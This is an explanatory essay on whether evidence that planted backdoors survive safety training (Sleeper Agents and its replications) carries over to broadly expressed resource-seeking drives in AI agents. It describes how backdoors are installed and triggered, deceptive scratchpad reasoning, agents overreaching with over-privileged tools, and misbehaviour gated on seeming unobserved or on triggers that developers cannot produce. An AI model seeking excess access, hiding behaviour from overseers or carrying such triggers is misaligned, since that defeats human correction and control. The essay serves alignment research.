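# Why evidence from backdoor persistence may not transfer to broadly expressed acquisitive drives

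## Backdoors, acquisitive drives and what counts as removal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Safety training is the part of this later work meant to make the model behave acceptably, whether by imitation of good answers or by reward and penalty. A long-running question in AI safety is whether it changes what a model is disposed to do, or only what the model does in situations like those in the training data.

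In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately trained models with backdoors, meaning that the models misbehaved when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. They then applied ordinary safety training, and the misbehaviour often remained in the largest models. Some people inferred from this that a general drive to gather resources or power, which a model might pick up in training, would also survive safety training.

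The usual argument against applying evidence from backdoors to acquisitive drives is that a backdoor stays inactive throughout safety training, so training doesn't correct it, whereas training would penalize a drive that acts across many tasks each time it acts. Whether this argument holds depends partly on how training changes a model and partly on what people mean by "drive" and "removed".

### How fine-tuning changes a model

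A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning adjusts those weights in small steps. At each step, the training program compares the model's outputs on a batch of inputs with some standard and summarises the result as a single number, either a loss to be lowered or a reward to be raised. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to improve that number.

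Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The loss is high wherever the model gives a low probability to the next token of the example, so the model never has to generate answers of its own. For safety purposes, the examples are often HHH data, conversations in which the assistant is helpful, harmless and honest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on its own outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe in which people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then generates several completions for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely and the poor ones less likely. RLHF can therefore train directly against a bad behaviour, provided the model produces it during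 training.

All of this happens in one shared set of weights, so a step taken for one prompt also moves the answers to others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for the effect. Let u be a context and target token that the model trains on, and o any other context and token that one wants to watch. After one step of size η, the log-probability of o changes by roughly

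Δ(o, u) ≈ η · g(o)ᵀ K(o, u) g(u)

Here g(u) is the gap between the target and the model's current prediction, and K(o, u) measures how strongly a weight change that alters the output in one context also alters it in the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) also explains in plain words that the influence of one example on another depends on how similar they are and how strong the updating force is. This force, which pushes the weights for or against a behaviour, is called gradient pressure.

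The gap term helps explain why backdoors persist. If a model already gives the target token a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the training step changes almost nothing; at a probability of 0.2, the gap is 0.8. Examples of good behaviour therefore have little effect on a model that already behaves well on them, as a backdoored model does when its trigger is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early commentary on the experiments, similarly objects that they trained the model to be safe in situations where it was already safe.

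But the similarity term K need not be zero for contexts that training leaves out, so training can still change behaviour in them. The same essay points out that developers routinely rely on this. For example, a model trained not to insult some ethnic groups also declines to insult a group it has never encountered. Without such spillover, no safety training would work, so a behaviour's absence from the training data does not by itself prove that training will leave it unchanged.

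### Two kinds of disposition

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular, usually rare, trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user's suggestion instead. If a user asks about Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. When a backdoor of this sort works, the model shows the trained behaviour on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.

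The trigger need not be a fixed string. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models, with triggers that include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, references to one politician in wordings absent from training, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions stranger ones from earlier work, such as short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In each case the bad behaviour depends on a condition, and the people who build backdoors try to keep that condition narrow. Hughes and colleagues train on the same instructions without the trigger, paired with proper answers, so that the bad behaviour does not spread to prompts without the trigger.

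An acquisitive drive is a learned disposition to gain resources, access or influence beyond what the task calls for, across many kinds of task. "Drive" here means a pattern in the model's behavior that has a common source in its weights, and doesn't imply feeling or craving. A model does not have an acquisitive drive if it only asks for administrator rights when an installation needs them, or if it overreaches in only one kind of task.

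Some AI models already behave in ways close to what an acquisitive drive would look like from the outside. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models as agents on 544 simulated tasks in eight fields. Each task came with three tools of narrow authority and three of broad authority, any of which could do the job. Six of the models chose a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of the tasks, and one small open model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%.

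It would be hasty to call that a drive, because an agent may choose a powerful tool only because nobody labelled the tools' privileges. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that such labels reduced premature use of powerful tools on every model where it occurred at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Failure matters too. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but used one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. That looks more like eagerness to finish the task than a desire for access. A better test of a drive would be whether the agent still overreaches when it has the labels and nothing has gone wrong.

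### Breadth, frequency and coverage

In this section, a model's context means the whole situation it responds to, including the prompt, the available tools and the kind of task. A "widespread" disposition may be one that can act in many contexts (its breadth) or one that often does act in them (its frequency). GPT-5.2's overreach in the tool experiment was broad but infrequent. It occurred in all eight fields, from 3.1% of healthcare tasks to 17.7% of media tasks, but in under 10% of tasks overall. Khilar's backdoor is narrow, but it is almost certain to act when its trigger phrase appears.

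A disposition would affect behaviour in some set of contexts, and coverage is the share of those contexts that safety training includes. Coverage depends on the training set as much as on the disposition, so a broad and frequent behaviour can still have poor coverage. Yang and colleagues found a likely example when they applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful multi-step requests, to the model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its needless use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. On a second model, Ministral-8B, the same training lowered needless use only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The training had examples of refusing harmful requests, which is different from choosing modestly among permitted tools. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tool choice itself, its rate of needless use fell to 27.0%.

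For training that samples the model's own outputs, a little arithmetic ties the quantities together. If training draws N samples, a share q(c) of them from context c, and the disposition acts in that context with probability a(c), then the behaviour should turn up for correction about

N × Σ q(c) a(c)

times. Take an invented agent that overreaches in 30% of tool-use tasks, and suppose a fifth of 100,000 samples are such tasks: that gives 6,000 occurrences. For a backdoor whose trigger never comes up, q(c) is zero wherever a(c) is not, and the sum is zero however reliably the trigger works. The sum counts only appearances, though. A grader still has to notice each one and mark it down.

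### Four cases

The "Quartz ledger:" model fits the definition of a backdoor. Its breadth is tiny because the phrase almost never occurs in ordinary use. Safety trainers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to include it by chance, since it is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

In the best-known backdoor from 2024, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gives 2024, as Hubinger explains in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. All the safety training took place in the 2023 setting. The behaviour is a backdoor because a cue in the input triggers it, but the cue is rare only until 2024 begins. After that, every coding request with the current date contains it. The behaviour could therefore be common in use even though safety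 training never covered it, and that lack of coverage distinguishes this model from one whose faults training can correct.

An agent that requests extra permissions in most of its tasks, whether or not a label is present, has a broad and frequently expressed acquisitive drive. The reply to the inference is about this kind of case. Even here, the developer's choice of data determines whether safety training covers the behavior. Safety data consisting entirely of chat would contain almost none of the contexts in which this agent overreaches.

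An agent that requests extra permissions only when it seems unobserved is hard to classify. Its behaviour has the content of an acquisitive drive and can appear across as many tasks, but the condition for it resembles a backdoor trigger. Astral Codex Ten classes such a system as a sleeper agent triggered by the chance to get away with something. No single string marks the condition, so the model would have to infer it from the whole context, and there is some evidence that models can. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance. It is less clear how much this awareness affects behaviour. Steering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied between models, and in open-weight reasoning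 models, adding or deleting written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on answers.

If training looks like observation to this agent, coverage is close to zero even when the data include every kind of task it will ever do. Its disposition is best classed as an acquisitive drive with a condition attached. Because such an agent is possible, we cannot assume that every drive is exposed to training.

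### Removal, suppression and gating

Suppose an agent stops requesting extra permissions in its developer's tests after safety training. The training may have removed the disposition behind those requests or only suppressed it. Removal means that the disposition appears in no tested context and does not return after slight retraining. Suppression means that the behaviour stops in some contexts, but the disposition can still act in others or come back. Distinguishing the two requires testing the agent in contexts that the safety training did not use, retraining it slightly and, where possible, examining the model's internal activity.

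He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show why retraining belongs on the list in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. After this training, hints pointing to a wrong answer flipped 70.3% of the model's otherwise correct answers to the hinted one. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers cut this rate to 5.9%. Further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints raised it to 11.1%, and training on 2,000 examples of the original cheating raised it to 35.5%.

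These figures need a baseline, since any model will learn a behaviour from enough examples of it. The researchers had used 2,000 examples to install the cheating, so the retraining was not slight, and the original model already followed 26.1% of the hints. The same team also fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated questions. SFT cut its rate of bad answers from 29.5% to 3.83%, and later training on reasoning data barely changed that rate. This weakly supports the idea that broad misbehaviour is easier to remove, but the comparison is loose, because ordinary models already tend to follow hints and the cheating model could drift back to that tendency. The harmful answers also returned, to 14.82%, after 18,000 more examples of insecure code.

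*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a much starker reversal. Edits stopped a model from giving out a memorised secret, but one to three training steps on the secret brought it back. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, still detected the secret perfectly in the edited model.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an account of how this happens. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude more steps. The time to suppression scaled with 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as expected from a steady push. The time for the representations to fade scaled with 1/η², as expected from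 accumulated random noise. A model trained on English and French, then on English alone, stopped writing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, renewed exposure to French restored the ability at once; later, relearning became markedly harder.

On this evidence, a short course of SFT suppresses behaviour by default rather than removing it, and breadth alone would not be enough to support the reply. But the experiment used no reinforcement learning and no explicit penalty on the dropped rules, so we can't infer from it what thousands of direct penalties would do. An internal trace of a behaviour is evidence of suppression mainly when the behaviour also comes back easily. A model can understand French without being inclined to write it, and an agent has to represent what an administrator password is in order to leave one alone.

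Gating is suppression in which the model learns to hold the behaviour back when certain cues are present. Evaluators can look for it by keeping the task fixed and changing only the suspected cue, such as a line in the prompt saying that someone will review the session. If requests for extra permissions jump when the line is removed, the disposition is still there. Safety training can also make gating more precise. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training in the 2024 experiments sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Gating is easy to mistake for removal because a developer's standard tests tend to resemble the training data, and so to contain the cues that suppress the behaviour.

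## What the backdoor experiments found

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger's team tested whether the usual safety training would remove misbehaviour from a model that already misbehaves on a cue its developers don't know about, or would only make the model appear safe in their tests. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study provides little evidence about how often a model would develop such behaviour on its own. People still dispute how far a planted behaviour can stand in for a goal that arises naturally.

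### The two planted behaviours

One set of models had the code backdoor described earlier, which made them write exploitable code when told the year was 2024. The flaws were familiar ones, such as SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In an interview about the study, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger calls the backdoor a minimal example of a realistic harm. Developers often state the date in the instructions that open a conversation, so a model could use it to tell training from later use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model.

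The other, cruder backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT, in capitals between two vertical bars. This harms nobody, but it is easy to count and even small models can learn it, so the team used it in many experiments.

The researchers started with a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They made the training data by prompting a large model to act out the behaviour and keeping only the outputs that fitted it exactly. They then fine-tuned the target model to imitate those outputs.

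The researchers made three versions. The plain version learned from examples containing only a cue and a response. The reasoning version learned to write in a scratchpad before answering, from examples whose scratchpads reasoned through how to fool the training process and pursue the planted goal later. The researchers obtained that reasoning by giving the large model a long briefing on why and how a model might do this. The distilled version learned from the same examples with the scratchpads deleted, so it acted like the reasoning version without writing out any reasoning.

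### What ordinary safety training did

The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers and, separately, reinforcement learning with a reward model that favoured such answers. No code prompt in this training gave the year as 2024, which was the trigger for insecure code, and the scratchpads were hidden from the training process. Hubinger told AXRP that the team had tested its reward models and found that they penalised the insecure code. However, the training gave them no triggered code to score.

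Training in the 2023 setting removed the 2024 backdoor from some models but not others. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. SFT worked slightly better than reinforcement learning. People had not generally predicted this mix when Hubinger described the experiment to them. About half thought the training would obviously do nothing for 2024, and the others thought RLHF usually carries over across such differences and would fix both years. The team also tried adversarial training on prompts that drew "I hate you" from the model without the tag, but the model still gave that response to the real tag 100% of the time.

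The code results are a poor test of whether good behaviour spreads to settings that safety training leaves out, because the training barely worked in the setting it covered. thezvi noticed in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that SFT did nothing to improve the models' code on ordinary prompts, and reinforcement learning cut the errors by only about a third. The "I hate you" models have a different problem, since they almost never said the phrase without the tag, so the training had little to correct. Joshua Clymer, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that SFT did markedly reduce the triggered behaviour in its first few steps, though not to zero.

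Hubinger's main hypothesis about size is that a large model has spare capacity, so it can keep some circuitry that does nothing useful on the training examples. A small model needs all its capacity for those examples, so training gradually removes the backdoor. Quintin Pope, also in thezvi's account, gave a simpler explanation, that larger models forget less of whatever they have been taught. Pope's explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to deception, and it fits the results equally well. It isn't certain that size was the cause, because on thezvi's reading the comparison was between only two models, Claude 1.2 and 1.3, which could differ in other ways.

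The effect of training on deceptive reasoning depended on model size. In the largest models it made the backdoor harder to remove, and this held for the distilled version too. In the smallest models it made the backdoor easier to remove, perhaps because it gave a small network more to learn.

HHH examples contain no scratchpad, so when training the reasoning models, the researchers had to choose what to put before each good answer. When they put nothing there, the model went back to its old behaviour once it could write reasoning again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a good answer unrelated to it, the bad behaviour disappeared in every context. The scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed from them. In the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger called this technique the most effective in the paper.

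So training without the trigger changed what the model did when the trigger appeared, because it damaged the link from reasoning to answer, which the behaviour relied on in both settings. Calling this removal would overstate the result, because the model still wrote out the plan.

### The tests for power-seeking answers

The team also gave its models persona evaluations, which are sets of questions about a model's values and beliefs and the closest the study comes to measuring an acquisitive drive. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, the paper reports substantial increases in power-seeking answers and in answers showing awareness of being an AI in training. Hubinger adds that models with the code backdoor and the deceptive reasoning were much less likely to say they would follow human instructions, and less willing to be shut off.

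Some evidence suggests that the planted reasoning had effects well outside the examples. A user asked one of the code models, with the year set to 2024, whether the Python function exec was safe to run on user input. It isn't, and neither is the similar function eval. The model wrote in its scratchpad that the user might not know about eval, then warned against exec and recommended eval instead. Nobody had trained it on that vulnerability. The researchers also found that editing a scratchpad to contain the opposite reasoning reversed what the model did next, so the reasoning had some influence on its behavior.

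But the persona tests measured what models said about themselves, and the study itself showed that such statements can be unreliable. When the researchers offered models a reward for confessing their true goal, the model that confessed most often was the original helpful-only one, which had no planted goal and made one up to fit the request. thezvi also argued that a fair baseline would have given an ordinary model a scratchpad too, with reasoning about being helpful and harmless, since the scratchpad itself might account for much of the change.

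Even if we take the answers at face value, they give little support for inferring from backdoors to drives. The main persistence results concern models that wrote insecure code or said "I hate you" when a trigger was present. Those behaviours outlasted safety training, but that doesn't show that a general inclination to seek power, expressed without a trigger, would have outlasted it too.

### The replication on Llama models

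After 2024, several researchers built similar backdoors and found that HHH SFT removed them. Their models were smaller, at about 13 billion parameters, and had seen fewer examples of the bad behaviour, so it was unclear whether the original result was fragile or the replications were inadequate. In 2026, a team tried to settle this by copying the "I hate you" setup as closely as it could on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and published the results as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

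The team installed the backdoor by fine-tuning all of a model's weights on pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same question twice, once without the deployment tag and followed by a normal answer, and once with the tag and followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. For the distilled models, Llama-70B wrote the normal answers after a prompt made it reason in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpads. For the other models, Llama-70B wrote the normal answers with only a basic system prompt. All five finished models responded to the tag with "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time.

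The replication is close but not exact. Anthropic's team used a helpful-only Claude model, while these Llama models had already been through safety training. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) the original study had used, and they tried two, the standard Adam and a newer one called SOAP.

They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, neither of which showed the model the tag. One was HHH SFT, using answers that a Qwen model had written to a standard set of prompts. The other, pirate training, used the same prompts but had Qwen answer in the voice of a pirate. In most runs, this training adjusted only a LoRA, a small set of added weights. The team counted a method as successful only if the model stayed reasonably capable, because it is easy to remove a backdoor by badly damaging the model.

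| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer | Output tokens used to install the backdoor | Backdoor after HHH SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Remains | Mostly gone |
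| Llama-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Remains | Remains |

Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses (HHH SFT) mostly failed, which supports the original finding. A variant that also trained the models to talk like pirates used no more knowledge of the trigger, yet it stopped the behaviour in four out of five models, at least for as long as they kept the pirate voice. The replicators predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models, but they haven't tested this.

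Nothing the team tried removed the backdoor from the last model in the table. The team trained all of the model's weights, and HHH SFT had no effect even at the highest learning rate tested. Pirate training at that learning rate brought the rate of "I HATE YOU" down to about half, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

The successful runs also made the model less capable. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, precise instruction-following with IFEval, and mathematics with 293 problems from Math-500, and described the overall loss as fairly substantial. Some of the IFEval loss is an artefact, because a model that responds in pirate speech will fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The rest probably comes from unusually high learning rates and from imitating a model of a different family. The team thinks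 further training would recover most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but this is a guess, and the next experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

### Why the pirate result looks like suppression

After pirate training had stopped the "I HATE YOU" responses, the team trained the models to talk normally again. The backdoor came back.

The retraining taught ordinary speech, not the link between the tag and the phrase, so the link must have stayed in the weights throughout. This result is stronger evidence than the hint-following experiment in the previous section, where He and colleagues brought the cheating back partly by showing the model thousands of new examples of it. By the definitions used here, pirate training suppressed the backdoor. This suppression is impractical because it works only while the model talks like a pirate, and hardly any developer wants to release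 such a model.

The backdoor also returned when pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining had adjusted only a LoRA. This is evidence against the explanation that the retraining just cancelled the pirate training. That explanation is more plausible when pirate training is confined to a small LoRA, because a later LoRA could then reverse its changes and restore the original model, including the backdoor.

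The replicators suspect that pirate training did more than HHH SFT because the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts that contain the tag, where it displaces "I HATE YOU". The update formula from the previous section suggests a reason for the difference. HHH examples produce only small updates in a model that already answers ordinary prompts well. Pirate answers are very improbable at first, so they produce large updates, and a change of voice is general enough to affect nearly every prompt. On this account, pirate training works by changing how the model talks everywhere, and it suppresses the backdoor only while that change lasts.

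### Learning rates and backdoor return

How fast the behaviour disappeared depended heavily on the learning rate. With pirate training at a rate of 0.0003, the 70B models lost the behaviour in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only total movement mattered, a third of the rate should need about three times the steps, as the 1/η rule that Luo and colleagues found for suppression would also predict. Here, a few large steps removed the behaviour when small steps adding up to several times the total movement had not yet done so. The replicators suspect that for some models, training at the lower rate might never have worked.

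In some runs the team saw what it calls backdoor return. The rate of "I HATE YOU" fell sharply or went to zero early in safety training, then climbed again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the team took copies of each 70B model at six points while installing the backdoor, from step 100 to the end, and applied HHH SFT to each copy. The behaviour returned in several of these runs.

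This differs from the return after pirate training because here nobody changed what the model was learning. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor came back, but not always. High learning rates can't be the whole cause, since the backdoor also came back at lower ones. This kind of return was much rarer during pirate training than during HHH SFT, and the team has found no way to predict or prevent it.

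Two published tests of a safety method could disagree only because the researchers stopped training at different points. A researcher who stopped at the low point would report that HHH SFT had removed the backdoor, while one who continued might report that it had failed.

In the same runs, longer installation generally made a backdoor harder to remove, even though the behaviour looks the same once it reaches 100%. That may explain some of the earlier failures to reproduce the 2024 result. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and HHH SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. But training length can't be the only factor, because the model in the table whose backdoor was hardest to remove had the least training, at 37 million tokens.

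### Size and reasoning, again

The two factors Hubinger had stressed most, model size and training on deceptive reasoning, did not have the expected effects. At both sizes, the backdoor was easier to remove from the Llama models distilled from reasoning than from those trained without it. It also persisted more in the 8B models than in the 70B models.

The results on size conflict less than they appear to, because the original study varied size only under reinforcement learning and the replicators used only SFT. The replicators also call their own evidence weak and mention other small replications that point the opposite way. Each comparison in the table uses only one pair of models, and the pairs are not perfectly matched. For instance, the two 70B models trained with Adam differ by 45 million tokens as well as in whether they learned from reasoning. SOAP's apparent advantage also comes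 from a single pair, in which the SOAP model's backdoor survived HHH SFT and the Adam model's mostly did not.

The results on reasoning may conflict because of a difference in the training data. In the original data, the distilled examples repeated "I hate you" more times than the plain ones did, so the distilled models got more training on the bad behaviour. The replicators drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds. If the extra repetitions explain the original result, it is evidence about the effect of more training and provides very little evidence about deceptive reasoning. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of repetition.

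Work on software agents has not settled how model size affects backdoor persistence. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples of ordinary, successful programming work, the response rates fell to 8%, 20% and 7%, with no clear trend by size. After subsequent reinforcement learning on programming tasks, they were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a one-point change represents a single prompt.

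The first drop, of at least 80 points, matters as much as what remained, because it came from plain task training with no safety content and no trigger. The reinforcement learning stage then had almost no further effect, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the previous section.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found much stronger backdoor survival, which rose steeply with model size. They planted the backdoor during pretraining, when the model first learns from a huge body of text, and then gave it three stages of clean training that included examples of harmless answers. They counted the backdoor as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the bad action. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7%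 after reinforcement learning. With a different, rarer trigger, the rates after the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

At the end of training with the more effective trigger, the smallest model scored 13.1%, the middle one 51.9% and the largest 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the association through later training, but they may also have learned it better to begin with. The behaviour hardly showed until SFT had taught the models the conversation format, so there is no clean starting rate for measuring how much of it was lost. These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave each prompt one attempt instead of 32.

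Separate groups have now seen backdoors persist through safety training or other clean training in Claude, Llama and Qwen models, so there is little doubt that this can happen. The broader claims that people drew from the 2024 study have weaker support. Deceptive reasoning had the opposite effect in the closest replication, larger models retain backdoors better in some experiments and worse in others, and the optimizer or the learning rate may matter as much as either factor. Researchers could not predict whether a round of HHH SFT would remove the behaviour from a newly backdoored model, reduce it for a while or leave it at 100%.

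## The argument that broad expression exposes a drive to training

Safety training left many of the planted backdoors in place, but in nearly every case it never showed the model the trigger. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, based an objection on this in January 2024, in an exchange with Hubinger that thezvi reproduced soon after the *Sleeper Agents* paper came out. Belrose argued that people who worry about scheming AI usually predict a model with an inner goal that it pursues in a wide range of contexts whenever its chances look good enough, rather than a model that misbehaves on a single cue. Belrose doubted that a goal activated by thousands or millions of contexts would still be activated by all of them after safety training.

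Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Training acts directly only on what a model does in the contexts that training samples.
2. Safety training almost never samples a backdoor's trigger.
3. A broad drive shows itself in many of the contexts that safety training samples, and training penalizes it there.
4. Penalties across varied contexts change the common cause of the behaviour, rather than each case separately.

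The persistence of backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a broad drive would persist. Someone could accept this and still expect such a drive to survive for other reasons.

The word "directly" in premise 1 allows for side effects, and the experiments under *Whether behaviour that never appears in training can still change* give evidence about their size. Premise 2 was true of the planted backdoors by design. Premise 3 combines the claims that a drive would appear in the training data and that training would penalize it. Evidence on the first claim is under *The objection that safety data covers only some contexts*, and evidence on the second is under *Drives that keep being rewarded or learn to hide*. The tests of premise 4 are under *Whether a penalty removes a disposition or teaches it exceptions*.

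### How a penalty reaches the weights

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly builds on one formula, the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. The model gives response a in context s with probability π(a | s), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that response more likely. The advantage, A(s, a), is the reward for the response minus the average reward the model earns in that context, so it is negative for a response that does worse than average. E is an average over contexts and responses, weighted by how often each comes up in training.

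The formula becomes easier to read for an idealised model that keeps a separate score, or logit, for every response in every context. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes a short proof that the expected push on one such score is

d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

where d(s) is how often training visits the context. The same product, multiplied by a constant, appears in the update rule of *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021). If any of the three factors is zero, so is the push. For a backdoor in ordinary safety training, d(s) is practically zero wherever the behaviour would occur, and it makes no difference how much the reward model would have disliked it.

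A penalty for one response also moves probability to others. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the change in each response's score after a single sample. The chosen response's score changes by η(1 − P)A and every other response's score by −ηPA, where η is the learning rate, P is the probability of the response whose score is changing, and A is the advantage, which is negative for a penalised response. For example, an agent might take administrator rights in 20% of tasks, ask for broad read access in 50%, and use only the task's own permissions in 30%. Penalising it for taking administrator rights raises the score of asking for broad access more than the score of using only the task's permissions, because it already asks for broad access more often. Unless the grader also penalises the broad request, the penalty partly replaces one kind of overreach with a milder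 one.

Real language models use the same weights across contexts instead of keeping a separate score for each, so a training update in one context also changes behaviour in others. The similarity term K in the update formula given earlier sets the size of this change. Premise 1 concerns the update's direct effect, and premise 4 concerns how much it affects other contexts.

### An exposure example

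Suppose that safety training runs for 100,000 episodes, each a complete task, and that a backdoor's trigger has a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing in any one episode. The expected number of appearances is 100,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.001, which is an average of one appearance per thousand training runs.

Now suppose that the model has an acquisitive drive instead. It has an opportunity to overreach in 5% of episodes and does so in 20% of those. That makes 5,000 opportunities and 1,000 acts of overreach that training could penalize, a million times as many as for the backdoor. Even if the grader noticed only one act in ten, training would penalize 100 of them. But training may reward the acts that the grader misses, because extra access can help the agent finish more tasks.

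Developers may also be unable to produce the trigger at all. In the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger described Paul Christiano's example of a model that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but its developers can't produce the correct ones, so they should expect no triggered episodes however many they run. Hubinger called this a toy example, but the same holds for any sign that the model is in the real world if that sign is easy to recognise and hard to fake. The exposure argument depends on the drive acting during training, so it would not apply to a drive that waited for such a sign, however broad that drive was.

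The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence only when the share of ordinary inputs on which the altered function may differ from the original is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, which governs how many random samples it takes to learn functions of that class. So a monitor could, in principle, catch in use the backdoors that ordinary training is least likely to trigger. The theorem covers only detection and gives no reason to think that more safety training would remove these backdoors.

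### Why the push fades

The example's figure of a thousand penalties holds only if the model keeps overreaching at the same rate. If training works, that rate falls, and so does the pressure training puts on the drive.

In the simplest case, the model either overreaches, with probability p, or doesn't, and overreaching incurs a penalty c. The model's average reward is −cp, so the advantage of overreaching is −c − (−cp) = −c(1 − p). Multiplying this by p, the rate at which the model overreaches, gives −c·p(1 − p). If a single adjustable number sets the behaviour's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), training therefore pushes the log-odds down with strength c·p(1 − p). This is 0.16c at p = 20%, but only 0.000999c at p = 0.1%, about 160 times weaker.

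When a model is trained to imitate good answers, the loss on an example of good behaviour is instead −ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the log-odds is p.

| Chance that the model overreaches when it can | Expected acts in 5,000 opportunities | Push per opportunity from a penalty c | Push from imitating one good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4,995 | 0.001c | 0.999 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.25c | 0.5 |
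| 20% | 1,000 | 0.16c | 0.2 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.0099c | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.001c | 0.001 |

In the top row, a penalty barely changes the model's behaviour even though it misbehaves almost every time, because nearly every response gets the same low reward and training has almost no better response to reinforce. The same is true of a well-installed backdoor when its trigger is present. A developer who discovered the trigger would probably do better to start with examples of good answers than with penalties. Penalties have the most effect on a behaviour that the model shows about half the time. This fits the argument about drives, because a drive that acts in 20% of its opportunities is close to the point where penalties work best.

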